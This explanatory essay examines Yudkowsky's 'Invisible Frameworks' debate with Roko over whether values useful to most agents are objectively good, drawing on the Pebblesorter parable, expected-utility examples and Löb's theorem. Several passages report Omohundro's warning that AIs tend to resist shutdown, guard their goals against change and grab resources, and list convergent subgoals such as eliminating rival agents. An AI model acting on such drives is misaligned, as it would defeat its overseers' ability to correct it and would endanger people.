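# Yudkowsky's "Invisible Frameworks": can an AI's morality be objective without human values behind it?

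## What proposal was Yudkowsky answering?

"Invisible Frameworks" is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was then working out how to give a future AI goals that people could accept. It appeared on 22 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and closes a series from that summer on what words such as "right" and "should" mean. Yudkowsky argues that when an argument changes someone's values, something already in that person determines which arguments count, and that a preference for universal values is another example of this. Readers of LessWrong, the forum that later took over the series, reread it post by post. Their notice for this post, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, summarizes the claim as saying that anyone who considers changing their morals does so using their current "meta-morals".

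Yudkowsky was answering Roko, a regular commenter on the blog, who had proposed that agents should value for their own sake the things that nearly every agent finds useful. Roko called these universal instrumental values, or UIVs. Human values come from the history of one species, and he hoped to find values with a better origin.

### Chocolate and car keys

The word "instrumental" refers to a distinction that Yudkowsky had explained the year before, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away, so they put their car keys in their pocket to drive there. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, and they take the keys out again. The chocolate is (near enough) a terminal value, something the person wants for its own sake. The keys and the drive have only instrumental value, because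 the person wanted them as a way to get the chocolate and stopped wanting them when there was none to get.

Yudkowsky also writes the distinction as a small decision procedure. An agent has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It assigns a utility U(O) to each outcome O, and a probability P(O|A) to each outcome given each action A. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

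EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O|A), summing over all outcomes O.

In the worked example, a person's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so the person gives her penicillin. The utility function U represents the person's terminal values. Penicillin is not in U and has value only because it makes the sister's survival more likely. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, penicillin would lose that value, but U would not change.

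An instrumental value, on this picture, is a planning shortcut. Remembering that being in the car is useful saves working it out each time, but the shortcut has limits. Nobody tears a car's door off with a steam shovel to get in, for example. In the same post, Yudkowsky warns against treating such shortcuts as ends in themselves. He says people make this mistake in abstract philosophy, though they would never stand around opening car doors all day for fear of being stuck outside. Roko's proposal looks a lot like making the mistake on purpose, because he wanted to move the most widely shared shortcuts into U.

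He had grounds for thinking that widely shared shortcuts exist. In papers of 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs of almost any design will show the same few tendencies, which he called drives. A chess program, an AI built to raise a company's share price, and a "paperclip maximiser" (an imaginary AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips) have unrelated goals. But each does better with more computing power and raw material, and worse if somebody switches it off or rewrites its goal. So one should expect all of them to acquire resources, protect themselves and guard their goals against change, unless their designers take steps to prevent it. Omohundro offered this as a prediction about behaviour, and largely as a warning. He did not claim that acquiring resources is good, nor does that follow from his prediction.

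### The Pebblesorters

The other background is a parable Yudkowsky published earlier in August 2008 about the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, so they rely on intuition, which works well for small heaps and badly for large ones. The reader gradually notices that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles, meaning a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.

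Three thousand years ago a great leader declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers built many more like it. Over the centuries the better educated Pebblesorters grew uneasy about 91, and they eventually scattered every such heap, including the original one of 91 different gemstones. They were right by their own standard, because 91 = 7 × 13. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, whose product is 1957, and even the side that had favoured such heaps gave way. So the Pebblesorters have moral arguments, moral errors and what looks very much like moral progress, all about a question with a definite answer.

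The Pebblesorters then start building AI, and most of them see no danger in it. Smarter Pebblesorters have always made better heaps, so they assume a superintelligence would see which heaps are correct. Even if its first programmers had told it to build heaps of 91, they think, it would spot the error and rewrite itself. A human reader can see the flaw in this reasoning because humans are in the AI's position. People know that 91 is not prime, but a heap of 91 pebbles doesn't bother them.

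Yudkowsky used the Pebblesorters again in "The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?", on 14 August 2008, to address the worry that humans, too, are only following a peculiar taste. His answer depends on what the words refer to. When a Pebblesorter asks what it should do, it is asking what leads to prime heaps, which Yudkowsky calls "p-should", with "p-right" and "p-arbitrary" to match. When a human asks what is right, the question is about sentient lives, happiness, freedom and much else. Breaking up a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right, but it is pointless rather than right. Well-informed members of both species could accept both statements, so Yudkowsky concludes that they do not disagree, even though humans do what is right and Pebblesorters do what is p-right. He compares this to natural selection, which spreads genes and never spares a dying gazelle its pain, but does not disagree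 with humans about mercy because it has no views.

Yudkowsky went further than many of his readers expected by writing that humans really are better than Pebblesorters. He said he chooses the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right", and he denied being a moral relativist at all.

### The symmetry complaint

Roko worried that a Pebblesorter could have written the same post. If "p-right" replaces "right" and the two species are swapped, every sentence is as convincing to a Pebblesorter as the original was to Yudkowsky. A later commenter, A1987dM, made this substitution in one of Yudkowsky's remarks. Yudkowsky had said that humans happen to be the sort of beings who do good, by "a mere happenstance of a moral miracle"; in the new version, Pebblesorters happen to be the sort of beings who do p-good, by a p-moral miracle. Roko described the post as "entirely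 symmetric" under this substitution, which is what he meant by calling it relativism.

Roko illustrated the point by imagining that the two civilisations fight for control of the galaxy. A mediator tells them they have no disagreement, since the humans are already doing what they "ought" to do and the Pebblesorters what they "p-ought" to do. Neither side would stop fighting on hearing this. They certainly seem to disagree about something, and people usually call that something "what is right". Roko thought Yudkowsky had avoided relativism by changing the language. Most people use "right" partly to ask which standard to follow, but Yudkowsky had made it the name of one particular standard. With that definition, nobody can be a relativist, and saying that humans are better than Pebblesorters just means that humans do well by the human standard.

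Another commenter in the thread put this in terms of physics. Five years might pass on Earth while one passes on a fast spaceship, so physicists say that time is relative. Someone could define "time" as time on Earth and say that the traveller is talking about "s-time" instead. Time would then no longer count as relative, but nothing about the universe would have changed.

Yudkowsky replied that a clash of goals is not in itself a disagreement, since game theorists routinely study agents with different goals and call the results games or problems. He also said that he used "good" to mean things like people being happy and minds exploring new territory, which humans happen to respond to, rather than whatever humans do. A commenter called Nominull observed that if Yudkowsky is a moral relativist because a Pebblesorter might care about primes instead of morality, then he must also be a relativist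 about primes, because a human might care about morality instead. Yudkowsky thanked Nominull for understanding his point.

These replies answer the charge that Yudkowsky thinks anything goes well enough, but they do less to answer Roko's question, which is whether there is any reason to favor the human standard besides the fact that the person asking already holds it. Roko wanted at least a name for theories that try to give such a reason. He suggested "first-principles justified", gave Kant's attempt to derive morality from reason alone as an example, and thought he had a candidate theory himself.

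### Roko's candidate

The argument for UIVs extends Omohundro's observation from machines to whole civilisations. Let U stand for any idea of what is valuable in itself, and I(U) for whatever is useful to someone who holds that idea. Roko's examples are deliberately silly. If U is the number of living people with red hair, anyone who wants to maximise it will want progress in physics, engineering and economics, since these allow more people to live. Progress is useful for the same reason if U is the number of prayers said to Zeus. It also helps if U is the number of paperclips in the universe, a goal that doesn't involve people.

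Progress in turn needs knowledge and creativity, because one moment of genius can be worth a great deal of ordinary work. Nobody can tell in advance where genius will turn up, and people who all think alike produce less of it, so Roko added diversity and certain kinds of personal and political freedom. This last step is much shakier than the first. It assumes that new ideas come from a population of independent people, as they do in human societies, whereas a paperclip maximiser might do its research with a million obedient copies of itself. But the broader observation that unrelated ends call for strikingly similar means doesn't depend on this step. Roko stressed that this similarity is a substantive fact about the world, which could have been otherwise.

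Roko set that fact against Yudkowsky's symmetry. He defined UIVs as the one set of values that an agent must pursue first to achieve any other value. If prime heaps replace UIVs in that definition, it becomes false, since hardly anyone needs a prime heap to get something else. He compared this to a "universal property" in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relations to other objects and ignores what they are made of. In a simple case, 1 is the only positive whole number that divides every whole number, whatever anyone's taste. Roko wanted values that stand out by their position in the whole structure, as 1 does among the numbers. A commenter on the Pebblesorter parable had similarly argued that no goal could be objectively best if goals were unrelated, but that some goals lead to others.

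Roko also had a more personal motive. Yudkowsky had written warmly about laughter as something humans might be nearly alone in having. Roko thought it was arbitrary to demand that laughter go on forever. He enjoyed laughing, but he also enjoyed sweet food and making fun of people, and he would change himself to enjoy those two less if he could. If some of a person's likings should be removed, they need a way to tell which ones, and usefulness for every goal is at least a criterion that doesn't depend on the likings themselves.

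Richard Hollerith, another commenter on the blog, had for some time advocated a similar idea, which he called goal system zero. An agent following it would refine its understanding of physics and make itself more secure and robust, sending machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would do both regardless of what further goals they might one day serve.

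### Are the values universal?

A commenter in the same thread immediately objected to Roko's definition, saying that the proposed UIVs hold only for some goals under some conditions, and that for infinitely many other goals they are useless or unwelcome. The commenter listed kinds of exception, and examples are easy to supply. Some agents have preferences about mathematical truths, and an agent that wants 91 to be prime gains nothing from more resources. Some have goals that refer to themselves, and an agent whose goal is to own as little as possible will treat every new resource as a loss. Other powerful agents matter too, because a weak agent that starts gathering power may provoke a stronger neighbour and end up with less than it had.

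The comparison with category theory shows why the objection is serious. A universal property guarantees that at most one thing fits the description, but not that anything does. For example, no positive whole number is divisible by every positive whole number. Roko's asymmetry depended on the word "any", so a single goal that is better served without a given UIV is enough to break it. A claim about "most goals" would be easier to defend. Yudkowsky considers that version in "Invisible Frameworks", but his main reply there would apply even if the values were perfectly universal.

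A reader named Carl raised a different objection on Roko's own blog. Roko had written that a very large collection of agents would end up agreeing on the right thing to do. Carl pointed out that an agent trying to maximise suffering wants resources to go to agents like itself, while an agent trying to maximise pleasure wants them to go to pleasure-maximisers, and either would accept a smaller total if more of it went to its own cause. Roko conceded that his claim was ambiguous. He had meant that each agent, considered in isolation, would arrive at the same notion of what to do, which is a much weaker claim. Every agent might decide to "get resources", but each would want them for its own purposes. In Roko's own example of a war, humans and Pebblesorters are fighting over the galaxy because both find it useful, so a shared regard for useful things would not bring them any closer to peace.

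Roko was not recommending UIVs as the goals of a real AI, though some readers thought he was, and one accused him of being enthusiastic about a moral system "that would destroy us and our values". In the comments on "Invisible Frameworks" he wrote that using any brand-new philosophical idea, including his own, for the goals of a seed AI (a first AI capable of improving itself) would be "far too dangerous". He preferred to encode the values people already have, for example through coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. He wanted to use UIVs to give a precise statement of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He thought such a statement might be needed if the great changes came slowly and from technologies other than AI, because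 people would then have to decide for themselves, over years, what to become.

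## Why does Yudkowsky say that the appeal to objectivity is itself human?

Yudkowsky makes two objections to Roko's position in "Invisible Frameworks". He first criticizes the values on Roko's list, and Roko could have answered some of these complaints with a better list. He then asks why anyone should care whether a value is universal. This second objection gives the post its title and would apply even to a perfect list.

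### Problems with the list

Whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose utility function is only "Don't press the green button", so there is no button that every possible mind will press. To get around this, Yudkowsky suggests that someone could choose a weighting, a rule for how much each possible mind counts, and then ask which buttons a large majority would press. He thinks a large majority would probably press a button that gives the presser free energy.

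But the result now depends on the weighting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a value counts as universal if two thirds of minds, by weight, would pursue it, and there are only three kinds of mind. One kind, from Yudkowsky's book-length design for a benevolent AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), has a goal that it can achieve once and for all, and after that it has no use for anything.

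| Kind of mind | Presses the energy button? | Weighting A | Weighting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as much as possible of something | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| Has already achieved its only goal | No | 15% | 30% |
| Wants nobody to press the button | No | 5% | 20% |

Weighting A might reflect what engineers are likely to build, while weighting B might count all short computer programs equally. Free energy is a universal value under A, with 80%, but not under B, with 50%, even though the button and the minds are the same. Roko wanted values that don't depend on anyone's taste, but somebody has to choose the weighting.

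Whether most minds "do the same thing" also depends on how one sorts actions into kinds, as Yudkowsky points out. A reader in the later LessWrong discussion of the post asked what happens if the energy goes to one particular agent, say one that wants to maximise happiness. Other happiness maximisers will press the button and happiness minimisers won't. If every goal has the same weight as its exact opposite, at most half of the minds, by weight, will press such a button. "Give me free energy" does better only because "me" refers to someone different each time.

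Even if travel passes the test, Yudkowsky objects that an agent which makes travel a terminal value has lost the purpose of travelling. The shopping trip from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Chocolate is worth 10, walking to the shop subtracts 1 and driving subtracts 2. Walking gives 10 − 1 = 9 and driving gives 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent walks. If driving also has a value of 3 in itself, as Roko's proposal would have it, driving to the shop gives 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, and the agent drives to get the same chocolate. If the shop has no chocolate, the agent goes for a drive anyway, because 3 − 2 = 1 and staying at home is worth 0. And if it has time for either one walk to the shop or ten drives around the block, it chooses the drives, which give 10 rather than 9.

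Yudkowsky calls this double-counting. Driving was valuable only because it led to chocolate, and the 10 already includes that value. Adding 3 for driving counts it a second time, and the 3 remains even when driving no longer leads to chocolate.

Yudkowsky had made much the same point in one sentence in 2001. Some subgoals are "convergent", meaning they turn up under many different goals. He called this an interesting fact about the range of possible minds, but added that "it doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". A commenter on "Invisible Frameworks" quoted the sentence and asked why he was still writing long posts about it.

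The 2001 text also gives the example of retaliation. An AI finds that hitting back at an attacker sometimes serves its goals, because it discourages further attacks. Making retaliation a goal in its own right would save the AI about a millisecond of thinking each time, but it would then also hit back when this does its existing goals more harm than good. Judged by those goals, the harm outweighs the time saved, so the AI keeps retaliation only as a means. Nearly any agent that did this calculation would reject Roko's proposal for the same reason.

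This shows only that the agent does worse by its old values. Something that began as a means can still be a good end. Humans value curiosity for its own sake, and few would want to be rid of it, although it presumably evolved because it was useful. But being a common means isn't enough to make something a good end.

Yudkowsky's last complaint is that the list seems to reflect human taste. It includes creativity but not driving a car, though both are useful for a great many goals. He guesses that Roko would feel uncomfortable about including driving and then look for a reason to leave it out, when he should be applying a test he had written down beforehand. Yudkowsky has no direct evidence for this guess about Roko's psychology, but the list does look suspiciously pleasant.

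Yudkowsky uses the term "anthropomorphic optimism" for the mistake of expecting a process that doesn't share human preferences to produce results that humans like. His usual example is biologists who expected natural selection to make animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. In a laboratory experiment he often cited, selection for small groups instead produced beetles that ate each other's young.

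A commenter called Marcello suggested a nastier candidate than driving: destroying every agent with different goals, which would be useful for nearly any goal. He bet that Roko had never considered it. Someone replied that this usually takes far too many resources, since animals rarely wage war on their own species. That is a fair point about animals of roughly equal strength, but it is less reassuring about an agent much stronger than its neighbours. In 2001 Yudkowsky had listed curiosity and self-improvement as convergent subgoals, alongside turning human bodies into computing hardware. He openly used human welfare to sort the list into subgoals to work with and subgoals to avoid.

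This complaint applies less to Hollerith than to Roko, because goal system zero doesn't mention freedom or diversity. Someone who accepts whatever values the test produces can't be accused of selecting their favourites, though they may end up with values that hardly anybody likes.

### Two meanings of "objective"

Yudkowsky then sets all these complaints aside. He lets Roko fix a weighting over minds and a way of sorting actions, and asks whether the resulting morality is objective. He answers "Yes and no", because "objective" has two meanings here.

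Once the weighting and the categories are fixed, the question "How many agents do X?" has one answer, whoever works it out. Roko's proposal is objective in this sense, which one might call objective in answer. But people also call a moral argument objective when they think it would move any mind that understood it, and an argument like that would be universally compelling. Roko's argument has two steps:

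1. Most agents find X useful.
2. So X is worth having for its own sake.

The first step is a matter of fact. A mind reaches the second only if it treats that fact as a reason to change what it values. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reason a meta-moral argument, and different minds respond to different ones.

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips. It hears that most agents find travel useful, checks the evidence and agrees. It may even act on this information, for example by building starships to trade for steel. Then Roko suggests that it should value travel for its own sake. The AI predicts the result of that change and judges it by the goal it has now. A version of itself that loved travel would make fewer paperclips, because it would burn fuel on journeys that produce none, so the AI declines. It has made no error of fact or logic, and Roko has nothing further to tell it that would change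 its mind.

According to Yudkowsky, the vast majority of possible agents would respond like this. That is awkward for a proposal that appeals to what most agents agree on. The proposal is still consistent, because Roko's rule requires an agent to value widely useful things and doesn't require the rule itself to be popular. But the agreement covers only step 1. Nearly all agents want travel as a means, though very few would value it as an end because it is widely useful.

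A Pebblesorter that gives up heaps of 91 on hearing "7 × 13" is in the same position as Roko. Whether 91 is prime has the same answer at all times and places, and Yudkowsky supposes that this gives the Pebblesorter the same feeling of objectivity that Roko gets from counting agents. Roko can see that something is missing, because he can ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime. He doesn't think to ask why anyone should care whether a goal is universally useful, because it seems obvious to him that it matters.

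For Yudkowsky, a framework is whatever in a mind determines which meta-moral arguments move it. Roko notices the Pebblesorter's framework because it differs from his own, but his own is invisible to him. He investigates whether creativity or laughter is universally useful, and never thinks of asking a different question. Yudkowsky finds the same thing in people who say that the correct morality is "of course" the one that helps you survive or makes you happy. They have decided which arguments count before they start, and someone who cares about more than survival has no reason to accept their choice.

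Yudkowsky says that universality seems obviously important to humans because they have a "universalizing instinct", a feeling that a valid argument ought to persuade anyone. He says that evolutionary psychology explains this instinct, but he doesn't give the explanation in the post. A plausible version is that humans have always had to persuade each other. "This is good for me" persuades few people, while "anyone would agree to this" might persuade a whole tribe, so people who thought and argued in the second way may have done better. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on this story. It only requires that there be possible minds that don't care about universality, such as the paperclip maximiser.

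His next comparison does depend on the instinct, though. Roko had quoted a long list of intrinsic goods by the philosopher William Frankena, which he found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It includes life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky called the list marvellous, and by 2016 it had a wiki page under his name, *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. Roko preferred his UIVs because Frankena's goods seemed to him like things humans merely happen to like.

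Yudkowsky asks how caring about universality is supposed to differ from caring about health. If someone defines health precisely, "How much health is there in this region?" has a single answer, just as "How many agents do X?" does. Only some minds care about health, but the same is true of universality. Both concerns evolved in humans, and Roko was using one to dismiss the other. Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should be acceptable to be moved by a goal's universality but not by health, friendship or knowledge.

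Knowledge and freedom are on both lists, so Roko and Frankena disagree less about what to value than about why. Roko thinks knowledge is worth having because it is useful for every goal, while Frankena lists it as valuable in itself and would keep it on his list even if it turned out to be useless.

### The comparison with arithmetic

Yudkowsky likens Roko to a system of arithmetic that contains proofs but no claims about whether its own axioms are trustworthy. The comparison comes from two posts he wrote earlier that week. According to *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, the main lesson is that people should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, and never just because they think it. He explains this with three formal systems.

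Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A statement is a theorem of PA if it can be proved from those axioms.

PA+1 has all the axioms of PA and, for every statement T, the extra axiom "if PA proves T, then T". These extra axioms let PA+1 prove more than PA, even though everyone who uses PA already accepts what it proves. For example, when T is "0 = 1", the extra axiom is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, PA does not prove 0 = 1, and therefore PA is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

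Self-PA vouches for itself. Its extra axiom is "if Self-PA proves T, then T". It looks almost the same as PA+1, but it proves everything, including that 91 is prime:

1. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence C that amounts to "if Self-PA proves C, then 91 is prime".
2. Suppose that Self-PA proves C. Checking a proof is just arithmetic, so Self-PA also proves that it proves C. Together with C, this yields a proof that 91 is prime.
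3. Self-PA is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 2. So it proves "if Self-PA proves C, then Self-PA proves that 91 is prime".
4. The extra axiom says that if Self-PA proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime. Self-PA therefore proves "if Self-PA proves C, then 91 is prime". But that is C.
5. So Self-PA does prove C, and by step 2 it proves that 91 is prime.

The same argument would work for any statement, not just "91 is prime". It applies Löb's theorem, which Yudkowsky explains in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. The argument fails at step 4 for PA+1 because the extra axiom of PA+1 covers only what PA proves.

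Yudkowsky gives a simpler version with pocket calculators. One calculator computes 2 + 3 and shows 5. Another computes the answer to "What do I show when someone presses 2 + 3?" Any answer it shows is correct, even 54. A third computes what the first calculator would show, perhaps by following its circuits, and also gets 5. Relying on a calculator is harmless if that calculator does the sum. The second one goes wrong because its answer depends only on its own output.

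In the moral case, PA corresponds to someone who is moved by particular arguments and gives no thought to what makes them count. Yudkowsky puts Roko here, as someone who treats "X is universally useful" like a proof. PA+1 corresponds to someone who can step back, describe that framework and say whether they trust it. They need another framework to do this, which they could describe in turn, and so on indefinitely. Self-PA corresponds to someone who thinks that whatever they end up calling right is right. In "No License To Be Human", published two days before "Invisible Frameworks", Yudkowsky insisted that this was not his view. He reasons about morality in a human way, but he doesn't think that doing so makes a conclusion right.

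The analogy helps keep these levels apart, but it doesn't extend much further. PA can express statements about its own axioms and what they prove, but it lacks the general claim that its theorems are true. Also, everyone can read the axioms of PA, while nobody has a full list of the arguments that would move a human being. The order of proofs doesn't affect which theorems PA has, but commenters worried that someone who heard the same moral arguments in a different order might end up with different values. Yudkowsky replied that he had never promised a single outcome.

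A more serious gap is that mathematicians trust PA because they think its theorems are true of something outside PA, the whole numbers. Roko and Yudkowsky were arguing in large part about whether a moral framework can be true of anything outside itself, and a theorem about formal systems can't settle that. Löb's theorem also doesn't show that people who rely on their own judgement will come to believe everything. Yudkowsky admitted that he uses induction (expecting the future to resemble the past) partly because induction has worked before. He had been unable to show that this was inconsistent, suspected that it might be valid, and allowed that Löb's theorem might not apply directly.

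### Using a framework without hiding it

Yudkowsky says that somebody who changes their morals always uses some framework to do it, so he isn't trying to persuade Roko to reason without one. Even asking which framework is correct requires some way of judging the candidates, and a paperclip maximiser would judge them by how many paperclips they lead to.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a framework is faulty just because it is human. He would let the universalizing instinct play a part in moral reasoning, as long as people notice that they are using it and that it is one human concern among many. He also points out that a framework can exist in a human brain without being about brains, just as the Pebblesorters' framework exists in their brains but is about prime numbers.

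So Yudkowsky keeps asking what is right. An AI built to Roko's specification would answer a different question and might fly starships around with no destination. He could agree with this AI that travel is useful to almost everyone and still say that the flights were not right.

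## Do the objections defeat the argument?

### Does the argument set the wrong test?

Roko replied in the comments that Yudkowsky was holding moral theories to an absurd standard, and he reduced the argument to a short proof to show this. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, so "every Turing machine" covers every mind that a computer could run.

1. A moral theory is objectively right if and only if every Turing machine agrees with it.
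2. Some Turing machine answers "I disagree" to everything.
3. So no moral theory is objectively right.

Step 2 is plainly true, so Roko rejected step 1. He thought other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", could single out some value systems as special. He had learned from arguments on the blog how easily people misuse words like "right", so he suggested calling such systems "objectively canonical" instead.

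Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, have a similar complaint. One commenter on the post said that we use standards to judge minds, not the other way around. A broken calculator, for example, doesn't refute arithmetic. In a later discussion on LessWrong, another reader added that no serious realist expects to persuade the irrational or the insane. For a realist, it is enough that people with the right abilities and motives can discover moral truths, as they discover mathematical ones.

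These complaints are right about step 1, but Yudkowsky doesn't rely on it. If he did, he would have to conclude that no moral theory is right, but he ends the post by saying he has decided to answer moral questions "the right way". He argues that UIVs are no more objective than Frankena's list in either sense of the word. Roko needed a third sense in which his own values are objective and Frankena's are not.

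Roko offered "objectively canonical" as that sense, since UIVs have a special position among values. But special positions are easy to find. Among the whole numbers, 0 is as special as 1, because every positive whole number divides it. Values also have more than one special position. Roko looked for things that help with every goal, while Aristotle looked for the opposite, a good that people pursue only for its own sake and for which they pursue everything else. Anyone choosing between these positions needs a reason to prefer one, or to care about special positions at all.

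The realist's objection holds up better. A realist can say that the paperclip maximiser has a reason to be moral whether or not that reason motivates it, much as a reckless driver has a reason to slow down. Yudkowsky shows only that the reason would not motivate the maximiser, which the realist already accepts. But the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks 91 is prime will eventually be surprised, for example when 91 chairs fit exactly into 7 equal rows. Ignoring morality does not lead a paperclip maximiser to a similar surprise or reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

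Moral realism doesn't help Roko much. Even if some reasons apply to every agent, he would still have to show that "most agents find this useful" is one of them, and he never did. Yudkowsky's argument against inferring value from usefulness therefore holds even if moral realism is true.

One reader tried to save the appeal to agreement by narrowing the audience. Under this reader's rule, Q, something is moral if a large majority of the agents who accept Q consider it moral. An argument based on Q should then persuade everyone who accepts Q. Suppose that 100 agents accept it, that two thirds counts as a large majority, and that 70 of them start out in favour of torture. The other 30 apply the rule and come to favour it too. If 70 had started out against torture, all 100 would have ended up against it. The reader saw this difficulty and didn't endorse the rule, but wondered whether it resembled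 the calculator that shows whatever it shows. It does, because Q makes the agents' verdict depend only on what most of them already think.

After thinking about the criticism "for a long time", Roko conceded that it was largely correct. He now said that finding universality compelling is itself a preference about values, and that someone could reject any such preference. He thought the idea of an objectively canonical system could probably be rescued, "but quite frankly, who cares?", though he added that Richard Hollerith apparently still did. He also called the concept of objective morality nonsense, which goes further than Yudkowsky's argument does.

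He still thought the exercise was useful, because it precisely stated an attitude he saw in much transhumanist writing and called "techno-worship". Yudkowsky's criticism of UIVs then applies to that attitude too. This seems fair, because someone who wants humanity to spread across the galaxy but can't say what for has much the same problem as someone who drives around without a destination.

### Is Yudkowsky's own view relativism?

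Several readers asked why humans don't have "h-right" if Pebblesorters have "p-right". One of them substituted the word into Yudkowsky's statement that he chooses the human perspective because it is right, and found that "because it is h-right" sounded much less convincing and not very different from "because it is the human one". Another reader doubted that humans share a single standard, so he wanted a separate word for each person, starting with "E-right" for Eliezer.

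The same requirement applies to the comparison with time on Earth and time on a fast spaceship, since physicists always say whose clock they mean. A commenter who liked the comparison pointed out that physics also has strict rules for converting between the two. At about 98% of the speed of light, one year passes on the ship for every five on Earth, and people in each place can calculate what the others will observe. There is no such rule for converting rightness into p-rightness.

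Yudkowsky answers that "right" names a fixed standard, as "prime" does. We don't switch to the word "h-prime" when a human does the factoring. In a later exchange, he imagined offering a man called Gary a pill that would change his preferences. Suppose it would make Gary enjoy cruelty. Gary refuses because the pill would change what he wants, but cruelty would still be wrong. If "right" meant "whatever Gary wants", he could make cruelty right by taking the pill.

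The philosopher Richard Chappell put this in terms of how words get their meaning. A speaker's desires determine which things the word "right" refers to, but the word refers to those things, not to the desires. If Chappell had a killer's desires, he could truthfully say "murder is right", but he would be speaking a slightly different language. Murder would still be wrong in the language he actually speaks. Yudkowsky described his own view as "real and objective, just not universal".

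None of this gives Roko the outside reason he wanted for favouring the human standard. Yudkowsky more or less accepts that no such reason exists, but he rejects the label of relativist.

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) made a related complaint about a later essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that no rearrangement of the physical world would make it right to slaughter babies, so what is right must be a matter of logic, "all the way down". Pigliucci agreed with much of the essay, but objected that logic needs axioms and that Yudkowsky had "sneaked in" the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He thought the axioms come from biology, particularly from the nature of conscious social animals.

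A commenter called Ian suspected that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagreed less than Pigliucci thought. Ian read Yudkowsky as saying that biology explains why humans care about this logical structure and not about paperclips. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky couldn't consistently say that after saying "all the way down".

Ian's reading seems better. Evolution could explain why Pebblesorters care about primes, but whether 91 is prime would still be a question of arithmetic. Biology is also an awkward source of justification, because it presumably gave humans some of their cruelty along with their kindness. Pigliucci is right, however, that logic doesn't determine its own axioms. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2008, when he wrote that there is always a framework.

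If everyone accepted the critics' objection and wrote "h-right", Roko would gain nothing, because his standard would need a prefix too, say "r-right" for whatever most agents find useful. The two standards would then have equal status, which is all that Yudkowsky's argument against Roko requires. Yudkowsky would, however, lose his closing criticism that Roko was answering moral questions "the wrong way". It would become "the h-wrong way", and Roko could truthfully reply that Yudkowsky was answering them the r-wrong way.

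Marcello, who had suggested destroying all rival agents as a UIV, doubted that the post was worth Yudkowsky's time, because he didn't expect anyone Yudkowsky might hire to still make Roko's mistake after reading the earlier posts. A couple of other commenters agreed. Yudkowsky answered that future AI researchers weren't his only audience and he wanted to write the arguments down "and be done with them".

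Many readers never worked out what Yudkowsky's position was, and he later wrote that he mostly regarded the series as having failed. ChrisHallquist (2013), in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, was puzzled that readers had struggled, since the posts had made sense to him. The most popular reply came from a reader called Ishaan, who blamed the vocabulary. Yudkowsky says that morality isn't arbitrary, and also that no argument will move every mind. These claims look contradictory to a reader who uses "good" for whatever a given agent thinks everyone ought to do. According to Ishaan, Yudkowsky uses it for roughly what humanity's CEV would endorse, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't care about. Ishaan called the dispute "an entirely semantic confusion". Much of the confusion is semantic, but defining "good" in terms of CEV creates problems that better vocabulary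 won't fix.

### Does the argument undercut CEV?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), illustrates "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions, and an AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree.

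One reader of "Invisible Frameworks" couldn't see why Yudkowsky would support using humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The reader argued that if a right goal stays right when most minds reject it, then either every human shares every right goal, or some people have right goals that others lack. In the first case, an AI could extrapolate one person's wishes and ignore everyone else's. In the second, humanity's CEV may leave out something right.

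Someone replied that the reader should separate goals that other people oppose from goals that they don't care about. If one person wants a candy bar and nobody minds, CEV will supply it. CEV won't grant a wish to kill somebody, because the victim wants to live. When people compete for resources, CEV will divide the resources among them, so a person who loves paperclips gets some, but not so many that others go without houses.

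The reader thought this was a sensible way to divide things up, but still wondered whether a right goal loses when it conflicts with a wrong one that has more weight behind it. Another commenter supposed that Yudkowsky expects humanity's better side to count for more in CEV than it would elsewhere, but this is a hope that does little to answer the question.

A better reply is that nobody knows whether humans share every right goal. Extrapolating everyone does no harm if they do, and avoids gambling on one person if they don't. If each person, after extrapolation, had a 60% chance of being right about some question, independently of everyone else, the majority view among 101 people would be right about 98% of the time. CEV pools people's judgement in a similar way, though it isn't a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky allows a strong wish of 10% of humanity to outweigh a weak and muddled preference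 of 60%.

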